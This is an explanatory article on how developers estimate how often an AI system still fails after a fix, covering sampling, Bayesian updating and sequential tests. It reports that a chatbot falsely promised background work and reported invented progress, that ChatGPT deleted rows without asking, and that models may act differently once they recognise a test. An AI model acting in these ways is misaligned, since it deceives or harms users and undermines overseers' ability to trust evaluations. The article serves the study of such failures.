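# Estimating how often an AI system still fails after a fix: monitoring and sequential testing on live traffic

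## What a fix leaves to be measured after release

Developers regularly find faults in AI systems that people are already using. They usually apply a fix (more training, a reworded instruction or an added filter), test it, and release the new version. The residual failure rate is the share of uses in which the failure still occurs after that release. Tests before release can put a rough ceiling on this rate, but to find the actual rate, developers have to look at live traffic, meaning real use of the released system.

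A chatbot may promise to carry on with a task in the background, which it cannot do, and later report progress it has invented. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who waited for hours because of such a promise. Suppose a developer retrains its model to stop this behavior and then runs 3,000 test prompts. A grader, the person or model that labels each conversation as a failure or not, finds no failures. How often might the failure still occur?

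If the true failure rate is r and the prompts are independent draws, the model passes one prompt with probability 1 − r and n in a row with probability (1 − r)^n. To find the largest r that would still give a clean run 5% of the time, the developer solves (1 − r)^n = 0.05 and gets r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, this is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) took the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* they recommend it for n above 30. Even at n = 20, it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

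If 3,000 prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures daily.

The range from zero to 0.1% is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if the same test were repeated many times, the method would give a range containing the true rate at least 95 times in 100. Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, who had begun to report keyhole operations with no deaths or lost limbs from injured blood vessels. For those reports, the rule gave upper limits on the true rate ranging from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on how many patients each report covered.

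The upper end of the interval is a worst case and a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, on events that could happen but have not yet appeared in the data, warns that the 95% bound can backfire when people use it in later predictions or decisions in the hope of being cautious. The clean test is consistent with the retrained chatbot failing 10,000 times a day, ten times a day, or never.

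The figure of 10,000 also depends on exposure, the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred. Exposure might be counted in conversations for a chatbot or miles for a driverless car, and a failure rate means little without it. If users ask for long pieces of work in only a tenth of conversations, and the 3,000 prompts were all requests of that kind, the daily exposure is 1 million and the ceiling drops to 1,000 failures.

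More testing lowers the upper bound on failures, but slowly. To bring it down to ten failures a day across 10 million conversations, the developer would need to test 3 million prompts without a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. They point out that this difference in scale alone can hide a failure, even when the test prompts come from the same pool as the live ones.

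### Why the live rate can differ from the tested one

Test prompts and live prompts usually do not come from the same pool, and then the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate for test prompts, not for live ones. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, and they found many prompts for which it is below 1% but above zero. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe. The residual failure rate is the average of these probabilities over live prompts, and the tested rate is the average over test prompts. The two rates diverge if the two sets of prompts differ, if live prompts change after the test, or if the model answers the same prompt differently once it detects a test.

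Differences in the prompts are the best documented of these. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's own models, notes that test designers write prompts by hand, generate them, or pick them for difficulty. One of OpenAI's standard test sets consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For extremist content, that set gave a failure rate of 0.0% for each of four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In live traffic, the rate for the same models ranged from 0.1 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses. Sample size accounts for part of that gap, since even at 4.6 per 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 live prompts would produce a failure only about one time in eight. But the set can also overestimate the rate. For hateful content, it gave GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 15.9%, about 400 times the live rate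 of 38 per 100,000. Testing on hard prompts can help find weaknesses, but the score gives almost no information about how often failures occur in live traffic.

Real use is also more varied than any test set. *PosteriorBench* (2026) cites this variety and the number of calls as reasons why behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. Sheahan gives an example that a test writer would have been unlikely to anticipate. A user asked for a spreadsheet macro in wording that could mean deleting certain cells or deleting whole rows. ChatGPT chose whole rows, without asking and without a backup, and the user lost the data.

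A failure's overall rate can also change over time because people use the product for different things. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports such a shift. If a failure affected one in 1,000 writing requests and no other requests, its overall rate would have fallen over that period from 34 to 21 per 100,000 requests, a drop of 38%, with no change to the model. A developer that released an ineffective fix during that period could have mistaken the drop for evidence that the fix worked.

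Individual users change as well. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task, so exposure grows even when the number of users does not. These changes are slow, so a comparison over a few weeks would pick up less of them, but it would still be affected. In the data of Williams and colleagues, the rate for a typical category of misbehaviour varied more within the lifetime of one model than between that model and the next. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those periods, so users' habits cannot explain all of that variation.

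The evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test is thinner and more mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that if a model recognises a test and acts on it, the results may no longer predict its behaviour in deployment. OpenAI stated in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment tests. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing a model's explicit remarks about being tested changed its answers little, if at all. Those remarks may be a poor measure of awareness, since a newer model can get better at identifying tests while mentioning them less. The UK case study also points out that if the task itself makes a model suspicious, and users bring the same task, the model will be suspicious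 in real use too, so the test remains a fair guide.

### Three questions for live data

After releasing a fix, a developer may want to know whether the remaining failure rate is below a tolerable level, whether it is lower than before the fix, and whether it has risen since the release. People tend to call all three "monitoring", but a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. A fix that cuts failures from 100 to 20 per 100,000 has clearly worked, but it is still inadequate if the tolerable level is 5 per 100,000. A rate that has doubled since the release may still be well below the tolerable level.

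To show that the failure rate is tolerable, the developer needs an absolute estimate of it. That requires a random sample of live conversations, a count of the exposure it represents, and a grader that makes few mistakes compared with the number of failures it is looking for. By the rule of three, a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 requires graders to check at least 300,000 conversations and find no failures. Someone also has to choose the tolerance, preferably before seeing the data, and this seems to be a weak spot in practice. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists baselines and thresholds among the field's unsolved problems.

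To show that the rate has fallen, the developer needs a measurement from before the fix, made with the same sampling rule and the same grader. Some errors then cancel when the two rates are compared. If the grader misses a fifth of failures both times, the ratio of the rates is still right, provided that the grader wrongly flags few sound conversations. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) therefore advises developers to keep records of how the model responded before and after each intervention. The samples must still be large. If a fix halves a rate of 20 per 100,000 and graders review 100,000 conversations from each period, they should expect to find about 20 failures before the fix and 10 after. Chance alone could produce a gap of that size too often for it to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

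Even a clear difference after a fix may have another cause. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) compares batches of real conversations from before and after several updates to one agent, adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers. Around an update in April, the agent's overall quality index rose, but its critical failure rate also rose by 4.7 percentage points. The paper leaves three possible explanations for a shift in the quality index: the April update took several batches to show its full effect, an unrecorded change reached users, or the mix of interviews was different. These could not be distinguished using the change log. A control group kept on the old version over the same days would have ruled out the last explanation, because both groups would have drawn on the same mix of users.

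To detect a later rise in the failure rate, the developer must measure it repeatedly and balance false alarms against detection delay. A false alarm is a warning that the rate has risen when it has not. Detection delay is the time, or the number of reviewed cases, between a real rise and the alarm. Waiting for more evidence before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. *A Distributional Framework* gives formulas for comparing the model's current responses with either those of the previous period or a fixed baseline. A slow deterioration can go unnoticed in the period-to-period comparison, because each step is small, and still show up clearly against the baseline.

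### From event to estimate

All three questions depend on counts of failures, but a failure is counted only after several steps. The service must log the conversation in which it occurs in a usable form, and users' settings, contracts and privacy rules must permit the developer to review that conversation. The developer must then include it in a sample, and the grader must recognise the failure. Some failures are missed at each step. The table illustrates this with invented figures for one day's traffic and a true failure rate of 10 per 100,000.

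| Step | Conversations left | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Users talk to the system | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| The service keeps a usable log of 90% | 9,000,000 | 900 |
| Privacy rules permit review of 60% of those | 5,400,000 | 540 |
| The developer samples 1% | 54,000 | about 5 |
| The grader catches 80% of failures | 54,000 | about 4 |

The fix has cut failures from a thousand a day to about four, and chance alone could easily make a given day's count two or seven. Even a service with millions of users can therefore record too few failures to estimate the remaining rate precisely.

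The losses affect the estimated failure rate in different ways. Logging, permission and sampling remove whole conversations, including some that failed, so the rate stays accurate if the missing conversations fail about as often as the rest. Random sampling ensures this on average, but logging and permission do not. If the conversations closed to review fail twice as often as the open ones, the true rate is 14 per 100,000, but the sample still gives an estimate of 10. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business customers, API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, and they describe their rates as most representative of the traffic that remained. Participants in the NIST workshops also complained that logs were scattered across many machines.

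A grader that misses a failure, however, lowers the apparent rate, because the conversation stays in the denominator. In the table, this alone reduces the apparent rate to 8 per 100,000. A grader that wrongly flagged one sound conversation in 1,000 would add 54 false failures to the four real ones. Some failures are not visible when they happen. The spreadsheet macro looked like a reasonable answer until the user ran it and came back to complain. It would have been graded as a pass if the grader had seen only the first reply, or if the user had left without complaining.

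There are several kinds of evidence on how well developers can work back from the four to the thousand. Statistical theory provides methods for combining tests with live counts, checking results daily without accumulating false alarms, and correcting a grader's errors. Experiments let researchers compare monitoring methods on failures whose true rate they know. Measurements on live traffic show the rates in a real product, but most come from the developers themselves, who hold the logs. Case reports describe what companies did after a fix fell short, including when they returned users to an earlier version.

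## Combining test results with live counts

A developer who finds four failures in a live sample usually has other evidence too, such as tests that found no failures before the release and records of the old version. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining this evidence. It describes beliefs about the failure rate r as a probability distribution, called the prior before new data arrive and the posterior afterwards. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide how much a test prompt, or a conversation with the old version, should count towards the estimate of the new version's failure rate.

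### The update rule

For failures counted per conversation, statisticians usually choose a beta distribution as the prior. Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to r^(α−1) × (1−r)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α+β). If graders find k failures in n conversations, the probability of that result for a given r (the likelihood) is proportional to r^k × (1−r)^(n−k). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the exponents add:

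Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + k, β + n − k), with mean (α + k)/(α + β + n).

The developer adds the number of failures to the first number and the number of sound conversations to the second. Monday's posterior becomes Tuesday's prior, and seven daily updates give the same answer as one weekly update. *Hi3+3* (2020), a design for drug-dosing trials, treats a Beta(a, b) prior as worth a + b observations. The common default Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior, therefore counts as one conversation. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) describes a system that uses this method to keep a tally for each skill of an AI agent. It retires a skill when failures dominate and the skill's estimated success rate is below 45%.

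Where a system runs continuously, exposure is a stretch of time or distance and there are no separate attempts to count. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points to Poisson models for such cases. If failures arrive at a rate λ per hour, the probability of k failures in T hours is proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). The matching prior is a gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ), in which a acts as a number of earlier failures and b as the hours in which they occurred:

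Gamma(a, b) becomes Gamma(a + k, b + T), with mean (a + k)/(b + T).

A prior equivalent to one failure in 200,000 hours, followed by three failures in 400,000 hours of live use, gives a mean rate of 4 failures in 600,000 hours, or about 0.67 per 100,000 hours. When failures are rare, the two formulas give nearly identical answers, so the choice depends only on how the developer counts exposure. Both assume that failures occur independently. If a few users repeatedly send the same troublesome request, the observations are dependent, and Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent observations can hold far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

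### Pooling tests with live use

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 synthetic prompts without a failure, and live review then finds 4 failures in 50,000 conversations. The tests update a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior to Beta(0.5, 100,000.5), with a mean of 0.5 failures per 100,000. Adding the live counts gives Beta(4.5, 149,996.5), with a mean of 3.0 per 100,000. Without the tests, the live counts give Beta(4.5, 49,996.5), with a mean of 9.0 per 100,000. For a service with 10 million conversations a day, the estimate is 300 failures a day with the tests included and 900 without them.

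Full pooling is right only if the test prompts resemble live use, which is doubtful here. All four failures occurred in live conversations, which make up a third of the pooled sample. If the failure rate were the same in both parts, each failure would have a one-in-three chance of being live, and all four would be live only one time in 81.

A mismatch is also likely if the developer chose the test prompts for their difficulty. Zhao calls this debug testing, and it can turn up many faults that hardly matter in practice. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years. A fix that removes many failures found in testing may therefore barely change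 the live failure rate.

If the developer knows how the mix of test prompts differs from the mix of live ones, reweighting the test results can correct for the difference. Suppose half the test prompts ask for long pieces of work, but only 5% of live prompts do, and the model fails on 20 per 100,000 long requests and 1 per 100,000 of the rest. The raw test rate is 10.5 per 100,000, while the rate weighted to live use is just under 2. Reweighting can't correct for kinds of request that the test set leaves out. If the test found no failures, the reweighted estimate is still zero, but its uncertainty is larger.

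### Discounting the test evidence

Between full pooling and throwing the tests away lies the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the older data to a power a₀ between 0 and 1. As *From priors to performance* (2026) explains, a₀ = 0 leaves only the initial prior and a₀ = 1 is ordinary updating. For counts, this amounts to multiplying them by a₀. If the tests gave k₀ failures in n₀ prompts, the posterior is Beta(α + a₀k₀ + k, β + a₀(n₀ − k₀) + n − k). In the worked example, the choice of weight has these effects:

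| Weight a₀ | Test prompts count as | Mean rate per 100,000 | 95% credible interval | Probability that the rate is below 5 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 2.7 to 19.0 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 7.5 | 2.3 to 15.9 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 4.5 | 1.4 to 9.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 100,000 | 3.0 | 0.9 to 6.3 | 91% |

A 95% credible interval contains the rate with 95% probability, given the prior and the data. The last column is troubling because a developer with a tolerance of 5 per 100,000 could reach almost any conclusion by choosing the weight after seeing the live counts.

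One way to avoid that choice is to use a normalised power prior, which puts a prior on a₀ as well and estimates it from how well the two sets of data agree. In the example, if every weight starts out equally likely, the average weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 and the estimated failure rate is 6.3 per 100,000. But four failures give little information about the right weight, which still has a 16% chance of being above 0.5.

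The estimated weight also responds more strongly to disagreement than to agreement. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proves that as data accumulate, the weight goes to zero if the two sources differ at all, but does not go to one if they agree. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that this holds approximately for failure counts of the kind used here. If live review had also found no failures in its 50,000 conversations, the average weight would have risen only from 0.5 to 0.56. By contrast, *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) chooses the weight that gives the best predictions, balancing the gain in precision against the error from borrowing from a different source. This method gives full weight to data that agree fully.

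None of these methods adds information about how test prompts differ from live ones. A developer would probably do better to set the weight in advance, based on how well test results predicted live failure rates in earlier releases.

### Evidence from before the fix

Adding the old version's counts to the new version's assumes that the fix did nothing. Using the old version's posterior as the new version's prior is a more tempting shortcut, because it looks cautious if the fix cannot have made things worse.

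*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves that it is not. In one of its examples, an assessor's beliefs about the old system's failure rate follow Beta(0.9, 900), with a mean of about 1 in 1,000, and the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. If the new system then handles 100,000 uses without failing, the shortcut gives an expected failure rate of 0.9 per 100,000. Other priors fit the same beliefs equally well, and the worst of them gives 2.6 per 100,000, nearly three times as high.

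A fix can turn a version bad enough to fail in testing into one just good enough to pass, so a clean run rules out less than it would have for the old version. Any doubt about the improvement makes the worst-case failure rate much higher. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, that rate is 11 per 100,000 after 100,000 clean uses, and more clean uses can never bring it below 8.6 per 100,000.

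### Conservative Bayesian inference

Littlewood and colleagues were extending conservative Bayesian inference, a method Bishop and others had developed for safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems. The method starts from the objection that a full prior commits people to beliefs they cannot defend. For instance, the seemingly neutral Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior gives even odds that the system fails in more than half of all conversations. The prior would hardly affect the estimate after thousands of reviewed conversations with plenty of failures, but it can determine the estimate when there are few or no failures.

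The assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that, after updating on the data, gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed, for example that the failure rate is at most p.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work this out for autonomous vehicles. When there have been no failures in n miles and the prior confidence in the goal is θ, the worst prior has only two points. It puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. In other words, good systems are no better than the goal, and bad ones miss the claim so narrowly that testing has the least chance of exposing them. The confidence that survives is

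θ(1−ε)^n / [θ(1−ε)^n + (1−θ)(1−p)^n].

In their example, an assessor wants to show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rule of three requires 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor can justify 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the conservative formula requires only 69 million. With 10% prior confidence, it requires 476 million. The conservative method can therefore require less driving than the standard one if the assessor has good grounds for high confidence before the car is driven on the road. But it can never support a claim stricter than ε, however far the car drives.

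The worst case changes sharply once failures have been recorded. The least favourable prior may then place the good systems at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because a failure counts most heavily against a system that should almost never fail. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, for a slightly stricter claim and a record that includes 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles, compared with 6.3 billion under the Jeffreys prior.

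The chatbot example shows the same effect. Suppose the developer had been 80% confident that the fix brought failures down to 1 per 100,000 or fewer, and considered anything below 1 per million impossible. After 4 failures in 50,000 live conversations, the worst-case confidence that the rate is below 10 per 100,000 is practically zero, while ordinary updating on the live counts gives 65%. The worst-case figure is so low because the data conflict with the developer's earlier belief. At the goal rate, the reviewers should have found about 0.5 failures on average, but they found four. This gives the developer more reason to re-examine the original 80% than to dispute the formula.

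The method also shows how much new evidence is needed when evidence from one version is carried over to the next. Suppose version A of a car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If version B is certainly no worse, it needs no further driving. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, B needs about 19 million miles of its own. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed. This is because the calculation for B replaces the strong prior belief that justified A's lower figure with a weaker belief that B is no worse. Past a certain point, more driving by A without a death increases the miles B needs, because an almost perfect record for A makes B more likely to be the worse of the two.

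*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds that earlier evidence counts for similarly little when an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. The paper leaves software updates, the case closest to a fix, for future work.

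The most conservative prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it for the second claim can produce misleadingly good results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, make the same point about predictions of failure-free operation. They also show that the conservative answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor specifies more of the prior. Logs can also be incomplete. For example, a log might record that a car's safety monitor made a mistake, but not whether it missed a hazard or braked unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that apparently cautious use of such logs can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

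These results are theorems and worked examples, so their credibility in practice depends on whether someone can justify the stated beliefs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a related method to language models. It uses a set of priors and reports a range of reliabilities, but its experiments use benchmark data rather than live traffic.

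### Checking the posterior every day

Bayesian methods have a reputation for being unaffected by repeated looks at the data. Massonnaud, Manns and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of interim analyses on Bayesian and frequentist operating characteristics*, quote the statistician Berry: "There is no penalty for continual data analysis with the possibility of stopping".

The posterior depends on the prior, the data and the likelihood, not on the reason for stopping. Four failures in 50,000 conversations give a posterior of Beta(4.5, 49,996.5) whether the reviewers had planned to read 50,000 or to stop at the fourth failure. However, Jeffreys' rule, if followed strictly, gives a different prior for the second plan, which lowers the posterior mean from 9.0 to 8.0 per 100,000. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) counts such priors among those that cause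 problems when people stop early.

Checking the posterior repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the tolerance is 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, reviewers read 10,000 conversations a day, and the true rate is exactly at the tolerance, so they find one failure a day on average. The developer raises an alarm when the posterior probability that the rate exceeds the tolerance passes 95%. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, this takes three failures on the first day, five by the second or twelve by the seventh. Over the week, a developer who checks every day has a 16% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% for one who checks only at the end.

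The chance keeps rising after that. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020), in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*, note that anyone who tests a true hypothesis often enough will eventually reject it. They simulated a trial of a lung-injury drug with up to 50 interim checks and found that the rate of false declarations of success rose above the intended 2.5% when the thresholds stayed the same. Massonnaud and colleagues also find that false positives increase with the number of checks. They explain that, with a very vague prior, the posterior probability that a treatment works equals one minus the ordinary one-sided p-value, so the Bayesian rule and the uncorrected classical test stop the same trials.

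The action a developer can take at each check determines which error becomes more common. In simulations by Ryan and colleagues, checks that could only stop a trial for lack of benefit reduced wrongful declarations of success. By the same logic, daily checks that can only trigger a rollback will cause more unnecessary rollbacks but can't lead to a premature all-clear.

A Bayesian might reply that the long-run false-alarm rate at one fixed failure rate is the wrong thing to measure. If a company shipped thousands of fixes whose true failure rates followed the prior, at least 95% of the alarms raised at the 95% threshold would be correct, however often anyone checked the data. de Heide and Grünwald confirm a version of this by simulation. They stopped each experiment when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, and the stated odds were accurate when the true effects were drawn from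 the prior. When they fixed the true effect at a single plausible value, the odds at early stops overstated the evidence. This matters for a default prior such as Beta(0.5, 0.5), which assumes that half of all fixes fail in most conversations, because no company ships fixes that fail so often. The guarantee would be more credible with a prior built from the live failure rates of many earlier fixes.

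Drug regulators have not taken either side in the dispute. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration lets sponsors define success by a posterior probability. The guidance describes calibrating that threshold to a conventional error rate in some trials and using Bayesian measures in others if the agency agrees. Massonnaud and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee the Bayesian measures for every reader, because they depend on the reader's prior, and the disagreement grows with the number of checks.

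The usual remedy for a developer watching live traffic is to simulate the whole monitoring plan in advance and tighten the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. In the example above, a threshold of 99% brings the weekly chance of a false alarm back to just under 5%, though raising the alarm by the seventh day then takes fourteen failures instead of twelve. That threshold is calibrated for one week of daily checks, so monitoring with no planned end needs either repeated recalibration or a test whose false-alarm guarantee holds however many times the developer checks.

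## Tests that stay valid under constant checking

Daily checks make an ordinary significance test unreliable, just as they do a fixed Bayesian threshold. A 5% test keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% only if the developer runs it once, with a sample size chosen in advance. An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee no matter how often the developer checks the results or when they stop.

### How repeated looks inflate false alarms

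Cancer researchers faced this problem long before software companies did. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 trials and found that 33 had looked at interim results, though most had no rule for when to stop. Pocock then showed how often at least one of several 5% tests comes out significant when two treatments are equally good (second and fourth columns below). The third column shows the chance of at least one false alarm if a developer tests each day's data separately, which is 1 − 0.95^n after n tests.

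| Number of 5% tests | False alarms, testing all data so far | False alarms, testing each day separately | Level per test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | not given |

Testing all the data so far inflates the error more slowly, because tomorrow's total includes today's and the two tests tend to agree. But the chance of at least one false alarm still reaches 53% after 1,000 looks and approaches 100% as the looks continue. These figures are for measurements with a bell-shaped distribution. Failure counts are whole numbers, so a single test on rare failures often has a false-alarm rate below 5%, and repeated looks inflate the error from that lower starting point.

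*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows the same effect in simulated surveys where respondents choose between two invented profiles. The respondents ignored the profiles' attributes, so every significant result was a false positive. The simulation ran tests after every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The conventional test's false-positive rate rose far above 5%, while an anytime-valid test's rate stayed below it.

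Pocock's remedy was to make each test stricter, as in the last column. Like a tightened Bayesian threshold, this works only if researchers fix the number of checks in advance. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proves a general result about repeated checks against a fixed threshold. It implies that if each check has at least a 1% chance of being misleading, regardless of what happened before, the chance of a false alarm within 100 checks is at least 63%.

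### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test designed for data that arrive one case at a time. It compares two hypotheses by keeping a running score, the likelihood ratio:

Λₙ = [p₁(X₁) × … × p₁(Xₙ)] / [p₀(X₁) × … × p₀(Xₙ)].

Here p₀(X) is the probability of an observation under the hypothesis being tested, and p₁(X) is its probability under the alternative. The score starts at 1 and grows when the data fit the alternative better.

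Suppose a developer can tolerate a residual failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and fears that the rate is really 3 in 10,000. A failure is three times as likely under the feared rate, so each failure multiplies the score by 3. Each clean case multiplies it by 0.9997/0.9999, or about exp(−0.0002). After k failures in n reviewed cases, the score is therefore about

3^k × exp(−0.0002n).

The developer raises an alarm when the score reaches 20, which is 1/0.05. The table compares the number of failures needed to reach that score with the number needed for significance in a one-off 5% test on the same sample.

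| Reviewed cases | Expected failures at the tolerable rate | Failures needed, one-off test | Failures needed, score of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 16 | 21 |

In return for the extra failures, the developer can check after every case and never stop checking.

If the feared rate is true, the logarithm of the score grows on average by 0.0003 × ln 3 − 0.0002, or about 0.00013 per case. The alarm requires it to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which would take about 23,000 cases on average if the score landed exactly on 20. But the score triples at each failure and usually lands above 20, which statisticians call overshoot, so the average is about 26,000 cases.

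Wald's original test also has a lower threshold, at which the developer stops and accepts the tolerable rate. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) cites Wald and Wolfowitz's proof that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer cases on average, under either hypothesis, than Wald's test with exact thresholds. But exact thresholds are hard to calculate, so Wald suggested (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the permitted rate of false alarms and β the permitted rate of missed failures. With both at 5%, these thresholds are 19 and 0.053. They keep the sum of the two error rates within 10%, but one of them can exceed 5%. Thresholds of 1/α and β, here 20 and 0.05, keep both rates within their limits but make the test somewhat longer.

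A developer who only wants an alarm can drop the lower threshold. The test then never accepts the tolerable rate, but it is certain to raise the alarm eventually if the feared rate is true. Overshoot makes the test stricter than necessary. In the example, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at exactly the tolerable rate is about 3.5%, rather than the allowed 5%. Fischer and Ramdas use some of the remaining allowance by slightly enlarging each multiplier and cutting off any excess above the threshold. Their version never stops later than the original.

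### Ville's inequality and the betting interpretation

The guarantee follows from the average size of one multiplier. At the tolerable rate, this is

0.0001 × 3 + 0.9999 × (0.9997/0.9999) = 1.

So whatever the score is now, its expected value after the next case is the same. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. Suppose the developer stops when the score reaches 20, and that this happens with probability q. The expected score at stopping can't exceed the starting value of 1, and reaching 20 contributes at least 20q to it. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. The general statement is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939:

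P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

The word "ever" covers every schedule of checks, including one that the developer changes after seeing the data.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain the score as the wealth of a gambler. The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is m, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. After each case, the gambler reinvests everything. If X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean case, one round multiplies the gambler's wealth by

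1 + λ(X − m),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With m = 0.0001 and λ = 2, a failure multiplies the wealth by almost exactly 3 and a clean case by 0.9998, as in Wald's test. Nobody can expect to get rich from fair odds, so a gambler who turns 1 into 20 has given good reason to doubt the claim.

An e-process generalises this wealth. It is a running score that is never negative and, whenever someone stops, has an expected value of at most 1 under every version of the hypothesis being tested. In the example, the hypothesis includes all rates up to 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is lower than that, the gambler loses money on average, so the 5% guarantee still holds. The score can fall as well as rise. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) defines a p-value that stays valid on a continuously updated dashboard. Dividing 1 by the highest score so far gives one such p-value.

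Johari and Pekelis wrote for companies that compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen users, and the same approach can test whether a fix has lowered the failure rate. Suppose the old and new versions run side by side and graders review equal numbers of conversations from each. The new version should produce half of all failures if the fix did nothing, and a third if the fix halved the rate. The developer can bet on a third, multiplying the score by 2/3 for each failure on the new version and by 4/3 for each on the old one. If the fix has cut the rate from 2 to 1 in 10,000, graders need to review roughly 180,000 conversations from each version for the score to reach 20.

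The choice of bet affects the speed of a test but not its false-alarm guarantee. In the main example, the logarithm of the score rises on average only if the true failure rate is above 1.8 in 10,000, so a rate of 1.5 in 10,000 may never trigger the alarm even though it is intolerable. Ramdas and colleagues describe a remedy called the method of mixtures, which dates back to Ville and Wald. The gambler splits the initial money among bets on several rates and adds up the winnings. The total is still an e-process, and the bets on the wrong rates lose at most the money put into them.

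When the tested hypothesis is a single rate, such a mixture equals a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds between two hypotheses. Ramdas and colleagues note that this equality does not hold when the tested hypothesis contains many rates. This helps explain why the daily posterior check in the previous section could raise false alarms in 16% of weeks despite its 95% threshold.

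### Certifying that the rate is low

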